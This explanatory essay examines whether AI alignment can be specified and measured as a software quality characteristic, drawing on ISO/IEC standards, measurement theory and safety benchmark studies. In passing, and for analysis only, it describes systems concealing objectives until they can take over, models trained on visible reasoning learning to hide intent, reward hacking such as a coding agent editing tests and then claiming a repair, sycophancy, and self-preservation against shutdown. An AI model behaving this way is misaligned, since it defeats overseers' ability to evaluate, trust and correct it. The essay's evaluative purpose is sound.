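# Can Alignment Be Specified as a Measurable Software Quality Characteristic?

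## What a quality model is, and what it would have to capture

A software quality model is a structured list of the properties that make software good. Engineers use it to specify what they want from a system before they build it, and to check the result afterwards. The best-known models come from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and cover properties such as speed, security and ease of maintenance. Their general model for software does not include alignment, which roughly means that an AI system pursues what it should.

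Whether alignment can be specified as a measurable quality characteristic is a practical question as well as a theoretical one. The European Union's AI Act refers to AI "alignment with human intent" and to evaluating models with appropriate technical tools. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, object that the Act's treatment of auditing does not distinguish between the very different things an alignment auditor might look for, such as demographic bias and a system's ability to copy itself. Quality models exist to break broad terms such as "alignment" into narrower ones.

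### From characteristic to count

A hierarchical quality model has four levels. The top level consists of characteristics, which are broad aspects of quality such as security. Each characteristic divides into sub-characteristics; security, for instance, includes confidentiality and integrity. Each sub-characteristic has one or more quality measures, which are numbers calculated with a formula. The formula's inputs are quality measure elements, things somebody has counted or observed, such as the number of failed test cases.

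One branch is enough to show the whole chain. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the current product quality model, usually goes by its number, ISO/IEC 25010. One of its characteristics is functional suitability, which concerns whether the product's functions do what its users need, including needs that nobody has spelled out. A sub-characteristic of functional suitability is functional correctness, the capability to provide accurate results. For the formula an engineer turns to the companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC 25023, in the new draft of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026):

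X = 1 − A/B

Here A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. Suppose a payroll program has 40 functions, such as computing income tax, computing overtime and printing payslips. A tester checks all 40 against the requirements and finds 3 that give unacceptable results. Then A = 3, B = 40, and X = 1 − 3/40 = 0.925.

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on two judgements. A function counts as incorrect if it fails to give a "reasonable and acceptable outcome" for its intended objective, so someone has to decide what is acceptable. The tester also has to choose whether B counts every function or only those that a particular use requires. If the tester counts only the 10 functions that the office runs every month, and all 3 faulty ones are among them, X drops to 0.7, even though the program and its faults haven't changed.

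Most measures in the draft give a value between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Functional accuracy, for example, applies the same formula to the test cases for a single function, so an object recogniser that misclassifies 10 of 100 images scores 0.9.

ISO/IEC leaves users to decide whether 0.925 is good enough. It sets no pass marks in the draft, reasoning that the right values depend on the kind of software, the integrity level and what users need. It does note that functional accuracy above 0.9 generally indicates high accuracy, depending on context. A payroll office might well reject 0.925 if one of the three broken functions calculates income tax. ISO/IEC also warns that measured values depend on how good the testing was, so a tester who overlooks two of the three faults will report 0.975.

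The same draft distinguishes measures by where an engineer takes them. Inherent measures come from inspecting the design or source code, and behavioural measures come from running the system. Both measure product quality, which is judged on the system itself. Quality in use concerns what happens when particular people use the system in a particular setting. ISO/IEC treats sound structure as a prerequisite for good behaviour, and good behaviour as a prerequisite for quality in use. A prerequisite is weaker than a guarantee, and this will matter a good deal for AI systems. According to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, national standards bodies have finished voting on the draft, which will replace the 2016 edition under the new number 25000-23.

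The tree shape goes back to two American studies of the 1970s. *Quantitative Evaluation of Software Quality* (Boehm, Brown and Lipow, 1976) started from a flat list of eleven characteristics for Fortran programs. While drafting measures, Boehm and his colleagues noticed that any measure of understandability was also a measure of maintainability, since nobody can maintain code without understanding it. They rearranged the list as a tree in which the lower items are necessary conditions for the higher ones. *Factors in Software Quality* (McCall, Richards and Walters, 1977), a General Electric study for the US Air Force, reduced about 55 terms from the literature to eleven "factors" that matter to a buyer. It split the factors into "criteria" that describe the software, and attached metrics that were ratios of actual to possible occurrences, a forerunner of A/B. ISO/IEC 9126 made the idea an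 international standard in 1991, with six characteristics: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. Its 2001 edition made the sub-characteristics normative and introduced a separate model for quality in use (Botella, Burgués and colleagues, *ISO/IEC 9126 in practice*). ISO/IEC 25010 succeeded it in 2011, and the 2023 edition has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety, which is new.

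So the quality model can be extended. The draft even includes a procedure for adding measures, under which anyone who uses a measure it does not contain should specify how that measure relates to the 25010 model, or to whatever model they use instead. On paper, an engineer could add a characteristic called "alignment" and define a ratio to measure it, but it is harder to make that ratio meaningful.

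### What "alignment" can name

Researchers use "alignment" to mean different things. In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) even call it an "empty signifier", a term with no underlying meaning, which different parties have attached to their own goals. Jha and colleagues are more constructive. They treat alignment as a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word has to say what must agree with what. They sort the literature by how it answers that question and arrive at three ideals.

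| Ideal | What has to agree | With what | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Locally measurable behaviour of an AI system | The developers' intentions | A chatbot ignores an instruction or makes up a fact |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems deployed in realistic settings | Some external normative standard | A recommender maximises clicks, as its designers wished, and feeds addiction or polarisation |
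| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a future, highly capable system optimises for | Targets that do not involve a takeover | A system hides its objective until people can no longer interfere |

Alignment fits the existing quality models best when it is understood as task reliability. An aligned system in this sense does what its developers want, so alignment is very close to competence. A tester can list the tasks, count the failures and compute X much as for the payroll program.

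That is not enough for social judiciousness, because each of the recommender's functions may work exactly as specified, giving X = 1, while the system still makes some undesirable social trend worse. Many of the researchers who hold this ideal are also judging the software together with the people and institutions around it. An engineer would classify that as quality in use, and would then have to say whose normative standard applies.

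Takeover avoidance raises a different problem, because a system that optimises for undesirable effects in the real world counts as misaligned whatever its outputs have looked like so far. The argument behind the ideal is that a sufficiently capable system with an objective its makers would reject has an incentive to conceal that objective while they can still interfere. If that is right, a clean test record, which is all that A and B can supply, is compatible with both alignment and misalignment. Researchers working on this ideal have no superhuman systems to examine either. Jha and colleagues observe that they study proxies instead, such as the apparent preferences of current models, and recommend labelling the proxies as such.

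The list is not complete. Jha and colleagues mention "collective" and "bidirectional" alignment as notions that arguably fall outside it, and they argue that work towards one ideal can set back another. The main point here is that a requirement that a system "be aligned" is incomplete until someone specifies both sides of the relation.

### Honesty, corrigibility and goal fidelity

Faced with a broad word, a quality engineer splits it. Three narrower properties are natural candidates for the sub-characteristics of alignment.

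Honesty means not asserting something one believes is false in order to make someone believe it. Functional correctness cannot stand in for honesty, because a system can have either one without the other. A navigation assistant that gives an outdated street name because its map is old is wrong but honest. If the assistant believes a bridge is closed and tells the driver it is open in order to mislead, but the bridge has just reopened, the assistant is correct but dishonest.

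Corrigibility is the disposition to accept, and not work against, correction, modification and shutdown by those entitled to order them. A disposition is what a system would do across situations, including untested ones. If no one has ever tried to switch a system off, its record does not settle whether it is corrigible.

Goal fidelity is how closely the goal a system pursues matches the goal it was given, including when pursuing a different goal would bring more reward. Suppose a programming agent is told to repair a program and is rewarded for passing the tests. As long as repairing the program is the easiest way to pass, nobody can tell from the results whether the agent's goal is to repair the program or to pass the tests. The two goals lead to different behavior when editing the tests becomes easier than repairing the program.

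These definitions refer to a belief and a purpose, a disposition, and a goal, all of which lie behind the output. The payroll tester, by contrast, only had to compare the overtime function's results with the requirements to call it incorrect. The whole proposal depends on whether any count of outputs can likewise measure honesty, corrigibility or goal fidelity.

### Specifying, measuring and certifying

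People can succeed at specifying a property and fail at measuring it, or succeed at measuring it and fail at certifying it. Specifying a property means stating what would count as having it. Measuring it means assigning a value to it by some procedure. Certifying it means vouching, based on evidence, that a particular product meets a stated requirement.

The draft vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026) makes finer distinctions, which the payroll program can illustrate. The quality requirement might be that every function gives results correct to the cent. The measurement is 0.925. A rating maps that value to a level on an ordered scale. For example, a company might call anything between 0.9 and 0.95 "acceptable". Pass/fail criteria are decision rules, and a customer with a threshold of 0.95 would reject the program. Conformity evaluation is the systematic examination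 of how far the product fulfils its requirements, and a certifier would presumably base the certificate on it.

Software engineers have long known that a desirable property can be hard to test for. Boehm and colleagues found it fairly straightforward to state which functions and how much speed a buyer needs, but much harder to put maintainability in a testable form. Conversely, anyone can count the comment lines in a program without knowing what the comments are supposed to achieve. The definition of corrigibility above is at least the beginning of a specification, but it does not supply a measure. Even with a measure, a certificate would still need a threshold and someone willing to take responsibility for it.

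### Six conditions

Alignment, or any part of it, has to meet the following conditions to serve as a measurable quality characteristic. Conditions 1 to 3 concern the specification, and conditions 4 to 6 concern the measures. A certificate would depend on all of them.

1. It names the system and the target. Varshney and colleagues give the example of an AI system that supports mental health counselling in the United States and in China. In their sketch, the American version should favour individual, personalised strategies, and the Chinese version should give more weight to family and community. One underlying model could be well aligned in the first setting and badly aligned in the second, so a score with no target attached would describe neither.

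2. It admits of degree. McCall and colleagues made this a rule for choosing their factors: each had to be a relative characteristic, something one product can have more of than another. Takeover avoidance looks at first like a plain yes or no. That alone need not disqualify it, because a crash is also a yes-or-no event and engineers still grade reliability by the mean time between failures. The grading works for crashes because each one is much like the next. A system that deceives its operators once in ten thousand conversations, and picks the occasion, is a harder case.

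3. Its parts cover it. In the tree that Boehm and colleagues drew, the branches are necessary for general utility but not sufficient, and they acknowledged that some applications, such as those that need computer security, require further characteristics. ISO/IEC 25010 went without safety as a product quality characteristic until 2023. For alignment the corresponding worry is a system that scores well on honesty, corrigibility and goal fidelity and still does what it should not, perhaps because the goal it received was a bad one.

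4. Each part has a measure that tracks it. Boehm and colleagues easily found counterexamples to nearly all of their own simple formulas. One formula scored robustness by the share of risky operations, such as square roots, that the programmer had protected with a prior check. But a program that computes the hypotenuse of a right triangle takes the square root of a sum of two squares, which can never be negative, so the missing check costs nothing and the score falls anyway. Another formula used average module size as a sign of good structure. A program with 2 control routines of 100 statements and 98 computing routines of 5 statements averages 6.9 statements per module; with 10 of each, the average is above 52; and both programs are well structured. McCall and colleagues took a different way out with understandability, which they dropped as a factor because they judged that it was not quantifiable.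 They kept its quantifiable attributes as criteria for other factors. That made the model tidier, though buyers presumably went on wanting programs that people could understand.

5. The numbers support the comparisons and combinations that people make with them. McCall and colleagues asked people familiar with Air Force missions how important each factor was to a given system, scored the answers as 6 for very high, 4 for high, 3 for medium and 1 for low, and took averages. Suppose two raters call reliability "very high" and "medium", and both call efficiency "high". Reliability wins by 4.5 to 4. Now score the same answers 5, 4, 2 and 1, which keeps them in the same order, and efficiency wins by 4 to 3.5. The ranking came from the choice of numbers. Counts are safer, since 3 faulty functions really are three times as many as 1, but a plain count gives a broken tax calculation the same weight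 as a crooked payslip. Merging several characteristics into one figure is more doubtful again. Boehm and colleagues concluded that a single overall metric "may be more trouble than it is worth", partly because the characteristics conflict and users find it difficult to put numbers on their preferences between them.

6. The measure keeps its meaning outside the test and when developers optimise for it. Boehm and colleagues describe an experiment by Weinberg in which several groups of programmers received the same assignment with different criteria of success: speed of development, number of statements, memory used, clarity of the output or clarity of the program. On every criterion, the best result came from the group that had been told to aim for it. This is welcome when the criterion is the thing the customer wants, and a hazard when it is only a sign of that thing. AI developers can push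 much harder than Weinberg's programmers, because they can train a system directly on a score. Jha and colleagues cite the worry that training a language model to write out reasoning that looks unobjectionable may leave some of the unwanted behaviour in place and cause the model "to hide its intent". An honesty measure based on reading that reasoning would then go up without the model having become any more honest.

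## When a number counts as a measurement

An engineer can always write down a formula for alignment and compute a value, but that value may not measure alignment. Psychologists were debating this kind of problem long before chatbots existed. An alignment measure has to satisfy both measurement theorists, who object to averaging or multiplying numbers that only indicate rank order, and developers of psychological tests, who ask whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure.

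### The argument from measurement theory

According to the representational theory of measurement, numbers measure a property when relations between the numbers mirror observable relations between the things measured. Length is the usual example. Laying two rods side by side shows which is longer, and laying them end to end makes a longer rod. Numbers measure length if the longer rod always gets the larger number and the joined rods get the sum of their separate numbers. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky worked out the mathematics in *Foundations of Measurement* (first volume, 1971). They state axioms about the observations, prove that suitable numbers exist if the axioms hold, and prove how much freedom remains in choosing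 them.

Applied to alignment, the objection has four premises:

1. A number measures a property only if it mirrors observable relations between systems with respect to that property.
2. Those relations determine which arithmetic on the numbers makes sense.
3. People who use alignment scores will average them, multiply them and compare their ratios.
4. For honesty, corrigibility and goal fidelity, nobody has established relations rich enough to support that arithmetic.

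If all four are true, the result of the arithmetic depends partly on which numbers somebody happened to pick.

Premise 4 is the one that evidence could overturn. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a way to test it. Researchers would check, for instance, that a comparison between AI systems is transitive and gives the same result in repeated tests, and could then try to prove that a scale exists. Even a consistent order is a demanding requirement. Suppose testers rank three chatbots from most to least honest in three situations. The order is A, B, C when admitting mistakes, B, C, A when describing products to customers, and C, A, B when reporting what they did during a task. If "more honest" means "more honest in most situations", then A is more honest than B, B is more honest than C, and C is more honest than A. No set of three numbers can represent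 this ordering. Honesty in this sense would fail condition 2, that the property admits of degree, regardless of the formula chosen.

Software engineers had the same problem with complexity. In *Software Measurement: A Necessary Scientific Basis* (1994), Norman Fenton applied the representational theory to software engineering and concluded that the search for a general measure of software complexity was bound to fail. But he thought the theory could help engineers define measures of specific attributes of complexity. By the same reasoning, "honesty about its own mistakes" would be a better candidate for measurement than "honesty", and either would be better than "alignment".

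### What each scale allows

Stevens distinguished four main types of scale. A statement about scores is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no relabelling that the scale permits changes whether the statement is true.

| Scale | Permitted relabelling | Examples of meaningful statements | Example of a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any that gives different things different labels | These two answers failed in the same way | Codes for lying, evading and guessing |
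| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | A's median grade is higher than B's | A judge's grades from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a > 0 | A's mean is higher than B's; this gap is twice that one | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a > 0 | A has twice as much as B | Response time |

The difference between ordinal and interval scales matters most for alignment because so many evaluations rely on grades. Suppose a judge rates the honesty of answers from 1 to 5, meaning only that a higher grade is better, not how much better. System A gets 3, 3 and 3, and system B gets 1, 3 and 4, so A has the higher mean, 3 against about 2.7. Relabeling 4 as 10 and 5 as 11 keeps the order of all five grades, but B's grades become 1, 3 and 10, and B now has the higher mean, about 4.7 against 3. Both systems have a median of 3 under either labeling.

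Ordinal grades can still rank some systems. If A had at least as large a share of its answers as B at or above every grade, A's mean would be at least as high as B's under any labelling that kept the order. Neither system meets that condition here. All of A's answers reach grade 3 and only two of B's do, but one of B's reaches grade 4 and none of A's does. Which system is more honest then depends on how much worse a 1 is than a 3, compared with how much better a 4 is, which the judge never assessed.

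ISO/IEC's draft measurement standard raises the same difficulty in its safety section. One measure, the level of safety risk, uses a rated impact and a likelihood for each risk. Another, the maximum level of safety risk, multiplies probability by impact. Users may create their own rating scale or adopt a suggested seven-step scale, from 1 for "no safety risk" to 7 for "extreme harm cannot be avoided".

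If an engineer rates impact on the suggested scale, multiplying it by probability can rank a harmless event above a dangerous one, because the scale has no zero. An event that is certain to happen and has an impact of 1, "no safety risk", scores 1 × 1 = 1. An event with a probability of one in ten and an impact of 6, "extreme safety risk", scores 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

Starting the scale at 0 fixes that case, but the ranking still depends on the spacing between steps. "Significant" is then 3 and "extreme" is 5, so a significant risk with probability 0.6 scores 1.8 and an extreme risk with probability 0.3 scores 1.5. If the engineer instead assigns 8 to "extreme" and 9 to the top step, the extreme risk scores 2.4 and ranks higher.

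Multiplication would be sound if impact were a quantity such as money lost or people injured, but deceiving an operator has no obvious comparable unit. ISO/IEC also allows a safer rule, which gives a whole scenario the score of its worst risk once any risk falls in a specified danger zone. Picking the worst only requires ranking the scores, so plain ratings are enough. An annex to the draft sorts types of measure by whether they record size, time, counts or scores, but it doesn't explain that some scores can't be averaged.

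All this concerns condition 5, that the numbers support the comparisons people make with them. Developers of AI benchmarks often have trouble with this condition too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification, such as an industry standard or earlier research. The authors coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

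Yu and colleagues show how the spacing between scores can be justified in their own benchmark of how chatbots respond to adolescents in mental health crises. They started from a clinical scale with four action levels, 0 to 3, and used expert judgement to convert these into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The spacing is still a judgement, but people with relevant knowledge made it openly. It also changes how cases compare. On the raw levels, one case at level 1 and one at level 3 average 2, the same as two cases at level 2. On the experts' severities, the first pair averages 0.55 and the second 0.4.

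### How binding are the rules?

Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's rules. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), Frederic Lord told a story about a professor who sells numbers for football shirts. The first-year students complain that theirs are suspiciously low. Shirt numbers are nominal, but a statistician averages them anyway and uses the average to show that the first-years' numbers are far too low to be a random draw. Velleman and Wilkinson later argued in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993) that the right scale type depends on the question as well as the data. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to useful results.

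These critics are right that no rule forbids the calculation. If a company finds that the mean honesty grade of its chatbots predicts customer complaints, it has learned something, whatever the scale type. But Lord's statistician drew a conclusion about how somebody had handed out the numbers, while a certifier who says that A is more honest than B is drawing one about the systems. If that conclusion reverses when the same grade is written as 10 instead of 4, the certifier needs a reason for choosing 4.

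Counting avoids most of this trouble. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely solely or mainly on the share of responses that pass or fail, much like the A/B formulas of ISO/IEC. Problems arise when people treat a count as the amount of something else. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users. Similarly, a count of false statements is on a ratio scale, but honesty may not be, and the count may not measure honesty at all.

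### Whether a score deserves its name

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this last worry in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A thermometer maker can check a new thermometer against a more accurate one, but psychologists have no such reference instrument for anxiety or intelligence, so they have to argue indirectly. If a test measures anxiety, its scores should relate to other observations as a theory of anxiety predicts. The construct validity of a score is the degree to which such evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of the property it is named after.

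In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed carrying out part of this programme by measuring several properties, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Different measures of the same property should agree (convergent evidence), and should agree more than measures of different properties do (discriminant evidence). For alignment, a researcher might test honesty and corrigibility, each with multiple-choice questions and with graded conversations. The two honesty scores should correlate strongly across systems. If the two multiple-choice scores correlate more strongly with each other than the two honesty scores do, they mostly reflect how systems handle multiple-choice tests.

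Developers of AI benchmarks rarely go this far. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences and coded by 29 experts. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the review singles out alignment benchmarks as often aiming at contested notions such as harmlessness. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar properties, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Contested definitions fail condition 1, naming the system and the target, and no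 correlation can make up for that. If two honesty benchmarks disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may measure different things.

### From safetywashing to validity audits

In the best-known discriminant test of safety benchmarks, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety scores measured anything beyond general capability. They collected the results of a few dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't depend on how the scores are spaced.

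Many of the correlations were high. TruthfulQA, which researchers often use to measure truthfulness, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and its correlation was 81%. Math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate about as closely. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 79% for MT-Bench, which grades how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". The correlation for sycophancy, the habit of repeating back the answer a user seems to want, was −67%, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

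The TruthfulQA result fits the distinction between honesty and correctness, since a model that knows more scores higher without being more honest. A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability alone, since capable models might also be more honest. But a buyer who sees only the score cannot separate capability from honesty. The choice of formula can also determine how closely a score tracks capability. When Ren and colleagues scored how well language models judge their own uncertainty, the Brier score, a common formula, had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20%.

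Later studies tested more than the link to capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure and checked whether those in the same group rank the models alike. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Many correlations within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

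Desai and colleagues found that a shared format, meaning the way benchmarks collect and score answers, predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. The format had about twice the weight, 0.28 against 0.14. When they sorted formats into only two groups, benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, a shared format had a weight of 0.53 and a shared concept no longer helped the prediction. Campbell and Fiske's comparison is designed to detect this effect. Measures of honesty, corrigibility and goal fidelity that all use the same AI judge could agree because of the judge.

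BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, appears to be mislabelled. It uses questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons carelessly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. By contrast, benchmarks for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, clearly measured something distinct. They also caution that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several properties.

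*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one safety benchmark can stand in for another when testing AI agents, which use tools as well as answer questions. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and judges whether each is unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. If a fraction p of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets F1 = 2p/(1 + p). On R-Judge p is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69 without reading the records. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

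Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and scores them on how much of each task they complete. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 models by this score. It also recognised only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's completion score does not distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so part of the small model's lead may come from failed attempts. If so, the score makes weak systems look safe, and capability distorts it in the opposite direction from TruthfulQA.

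Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Harmlessness on AgentHarm and one of the R-Judge scores seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

Two 2026 papers apply similar methods to alignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* compares 33 alignment evaluations across several models. Pairs meant to measure the same property often agree, including two evaluations of sycophancy, but two evaluations of reward hacking do not. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, as when a programming agent edits the tests instead of repairing the program. A measure of goal fidelity would therefore depend on which of the two reward hacking evaluations its designer picked.

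*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scores 24 models on 37 behaviours and finds that most of them rise and fall together. One dimension accounts for 60% of the variation and the next for only 8%. The paper interprets this, along with an internal consistency of 0.978, as a sign that the behaviours measure something in common. The consistency figure adds little evidence, because the formula gives about 0.98 for any 37 items with an average correlation of 0.54. The common dimension also has a correlation of 0.72 with capability, but this estimate comes from only 19 models, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Self-preservation, which bears directly on whether a system would accept being shut down, seems to vary separately from the other behaviours. If that finding holds, a high general alignment score gives little information about corrigibility.

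These findings bear on condition 4, which requires each part to have a measure that tracks it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes what a good measure would have to rule out in studies of AI systems escaping human control. For example, an evaluation should be able to distinguish strategic deception from sycophancy, and should test whether the model was merely following instructions or repeating something it had memorised.

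Validation of this kind can succeed when the target is modest. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a questionnaire about how well an AI system's values seem to match the user's own. Its two factors are related to trust as expected, and are clearly distinct from finding the system creepy and from liking technology in general. But the questionnaire measures perceived alignment, so a system that flatters its users might score very well.

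### Can a statistical model recover the property?

A more constructive reply starts from the noise. No single question has to be a good measure of honesty if a statistical model can extract what many questions have in common. In the simplest version, the latent factor model, each score is a weighted sum of a few hidden traits plus an error that belongs to that test alone:

score = weight₁ × trait₁ + weight₂ × trait₂ + … + error

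Convergent and discriminant evidence then become claims about the weights. Two honesty tests should each have a substantial weight on the honesty trait, and a test of general knowledge should have a smaller one.

Item response theory goes further and also offers an answer to the objection about scales. In its simplest form, the probability that a system passes an item depends only on the difference between the system's trait value θ and the item's difficulty b:

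P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Adding the same constant to every θ and every b leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. But a gap of 1 in θ between two systems multiplies the odds of passing any item by e, about 2.7. If the model fits, θ is on an interval scale, and comparing means makes sense again. Premise 4 of the objection can then be tested. The three chatbots that ranked in a circle would fail the test, because the situation that was hardest for one was easiest for another. Desai and colleagues checked whether one trait could account for results on pairs of benchmarks with the same label. Assuming separate traits improved predictions by 0.032 for safety benchmarks and 0.012 for capability benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference is small, but it is some evidence against a single trait behind each safety label.

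Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to improve such models using data on 4,395 language models and 19 reasoning tasks. In a standard factor model, one trait accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that this trait largely reflected the language models' size. In a new model that included size explicitly and put the scores through a logistic transformation, the largest trait accounted for only 41%, and another for 36%. But a version with the transformation and without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The transformation stretches the scale near the top and bottom but keeps the order of the language models on every task, so even the number of important traits depended on how the scores were spaced. Relabelling the honesty grades exposed the same problem. The new model also predicted results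 on unseen tasks somewhat better than its main rival, but the difference was not statistically significant.

All 19 tasks test capability. Alignment poses a further obstacle because a factor model only describes how a population of systems varies. If every system in the population tells the truth when it suspects a test, the factor model will yield an honesty trait but won't show how the systems behave when they don't suspect one.

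### An index that measures nothing in particular

The last reply is to abandon premise 1. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) places approaches to measurement on a spectrum between representational and pragmatic. At the pragmatic end, the procedure defines the quantity, and people judge the result by its usefulness. The Apgar score is a good example. A doctor or midwife gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, and adds up the points. Nobody has shown that the step from 0 to 1 for heart rate equals the step from 1 to 2 for muscle tone. As Desai and colleagues note, the five signs need not even correlate. The score is still useful, because staff can use it to identify quickly which babies need help.

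An alignment index could work the same way, and it might be enough for many purposes. A company could combine a few counts into an index, record which of its chatbots cause incidents, and keep using the index as long as low scores help predict incidents. Conditions 4 and 5 would then matter much less, because the company would not be claiming that the index tracks a trait or has equal steps.

Whether a number counts as a measurement then depends mostly on condition 6, that a measure keeps its meaning outside the test and under optimisation. Doctors came to trust the Apgar score because they could compare it with what happened to the babies, who weren't trying to influence their scores. An index of task reliability can be checked in a similar way against minor failures, which happen regularly. There is no such record of outcomes for the concealed objectives that worry researchers on takeover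 avoidance, and developers may also train models on the index.

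## How earlier quality measures fared

Software engineers have had about fifty years to check their measures against outcomes, with mixed results. Failure counts have held up well. Complexity measures mostly turned out to track program length, and nobody has found a dependable general measure of security.

### ISO/IEC 9126 in practice

*The use and usefulness of the ISO/IEC 9126 quality standard* (Al-Kilidar, Cox and Kitchenham, 2005) reports the best-known test of ISO/IEC 9126, the predecessor of ISO/IEC 25010. In the experiment, 158 final-year computer science and engineering students designed a tool for managing projects across a network, then assessed their designs with attributes and metrics from the standard. Both the students and the experimenters found that the standard was ambiguous, that its set of characteristics was incomplete, and that the properties it measured overlapped.

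According to *A Research Project with Important Practitioner-Oriented Findings* in Communications of the ACM, the overlaps could make it unclear how to count an item, and some metrics required information that a designer could not have. The standard also gave no guidance on combining the separate metrics into an overall evaluation. The project was small and the subjects were students, so professionals might have coped better. But experience doesn't make an ambiguous definition clear, because two experienced engineers can each be confident in a different reading. The experiment also covered only design documents, a narrow basis for the paper's "serious doubts" about the standard as a whole.

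Much of the ambiguity came from the base measures. ISO/IEC 9126 contained more than 250 derived measures, calculated from only 80 base measures, which it described so briefly that users had to interpret them for themselves. In the payroll program, one tester counts 40 functions, 3 of them faulty, and reports 0.925. Another divides the same program into 120 smaller functions, finds the same 3 faults and reports 0.975. A customer who requires 0.95 would reject the program based on the first report but accept it based on the second.

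The successor standards still have this problem. *From Complexity Measurement to Holistic Quality Evaluation for Automotive Software Development* (2021) describes the example measures in ISO/IEC 25023 as often too abstract to implement directly. In the 2026 draft, ISO/IEC defines data integrity as 1 − A/B, where A is the number of corrupted data items and B is the number of components that need protection against corruption. If an intruder corrupts 50 items in a product with 10 such components, the score is −4, although most measures in the draft should fall between 0 and 1. This looks like a drafting error, but ISO/IEC recommends that engineers always use the measure.

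A quality model can also group the wrong things together. If learnability and operability both belong under usability, users who rate a product highly on one should tend to rate it highly on the other. Jung, Kim and Chung (2004), in *Measuring software product quality*, surveyed users of a packaged software product to test whether the standard's categories were correct and reliable, and offered the results as guidance for revising it. Jung (2007), in *Validating the external quality subcharacteristics of software products according to ISO/IEC 9126*, later examined the sub-characteristics that concern running software. Such surveys are limited because a satisfied user may rate everything highly and most users never see the code that determines maintainability.

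The standard worked better for classifying defects. In *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects* (Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues, 2012), six people with different levels of expertise used the researchers' extended guidelines to assign 78 defects from an industrial web application to characteristics and sub-characteristics. The classification was reasonably reliable even when the defect reports were incomplete, though more so for the six characteristics than for the 22 sub-characteristics.

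Splitting alignment into narrower properties should make it easier to measure, as Fenton argued about complexity, but each split also adds a boundary that people have to agree on. If a programming agent edits a test and then reports that its repair worked, one assessor may count this against honesty, another against goal fidelity, and a third against both.

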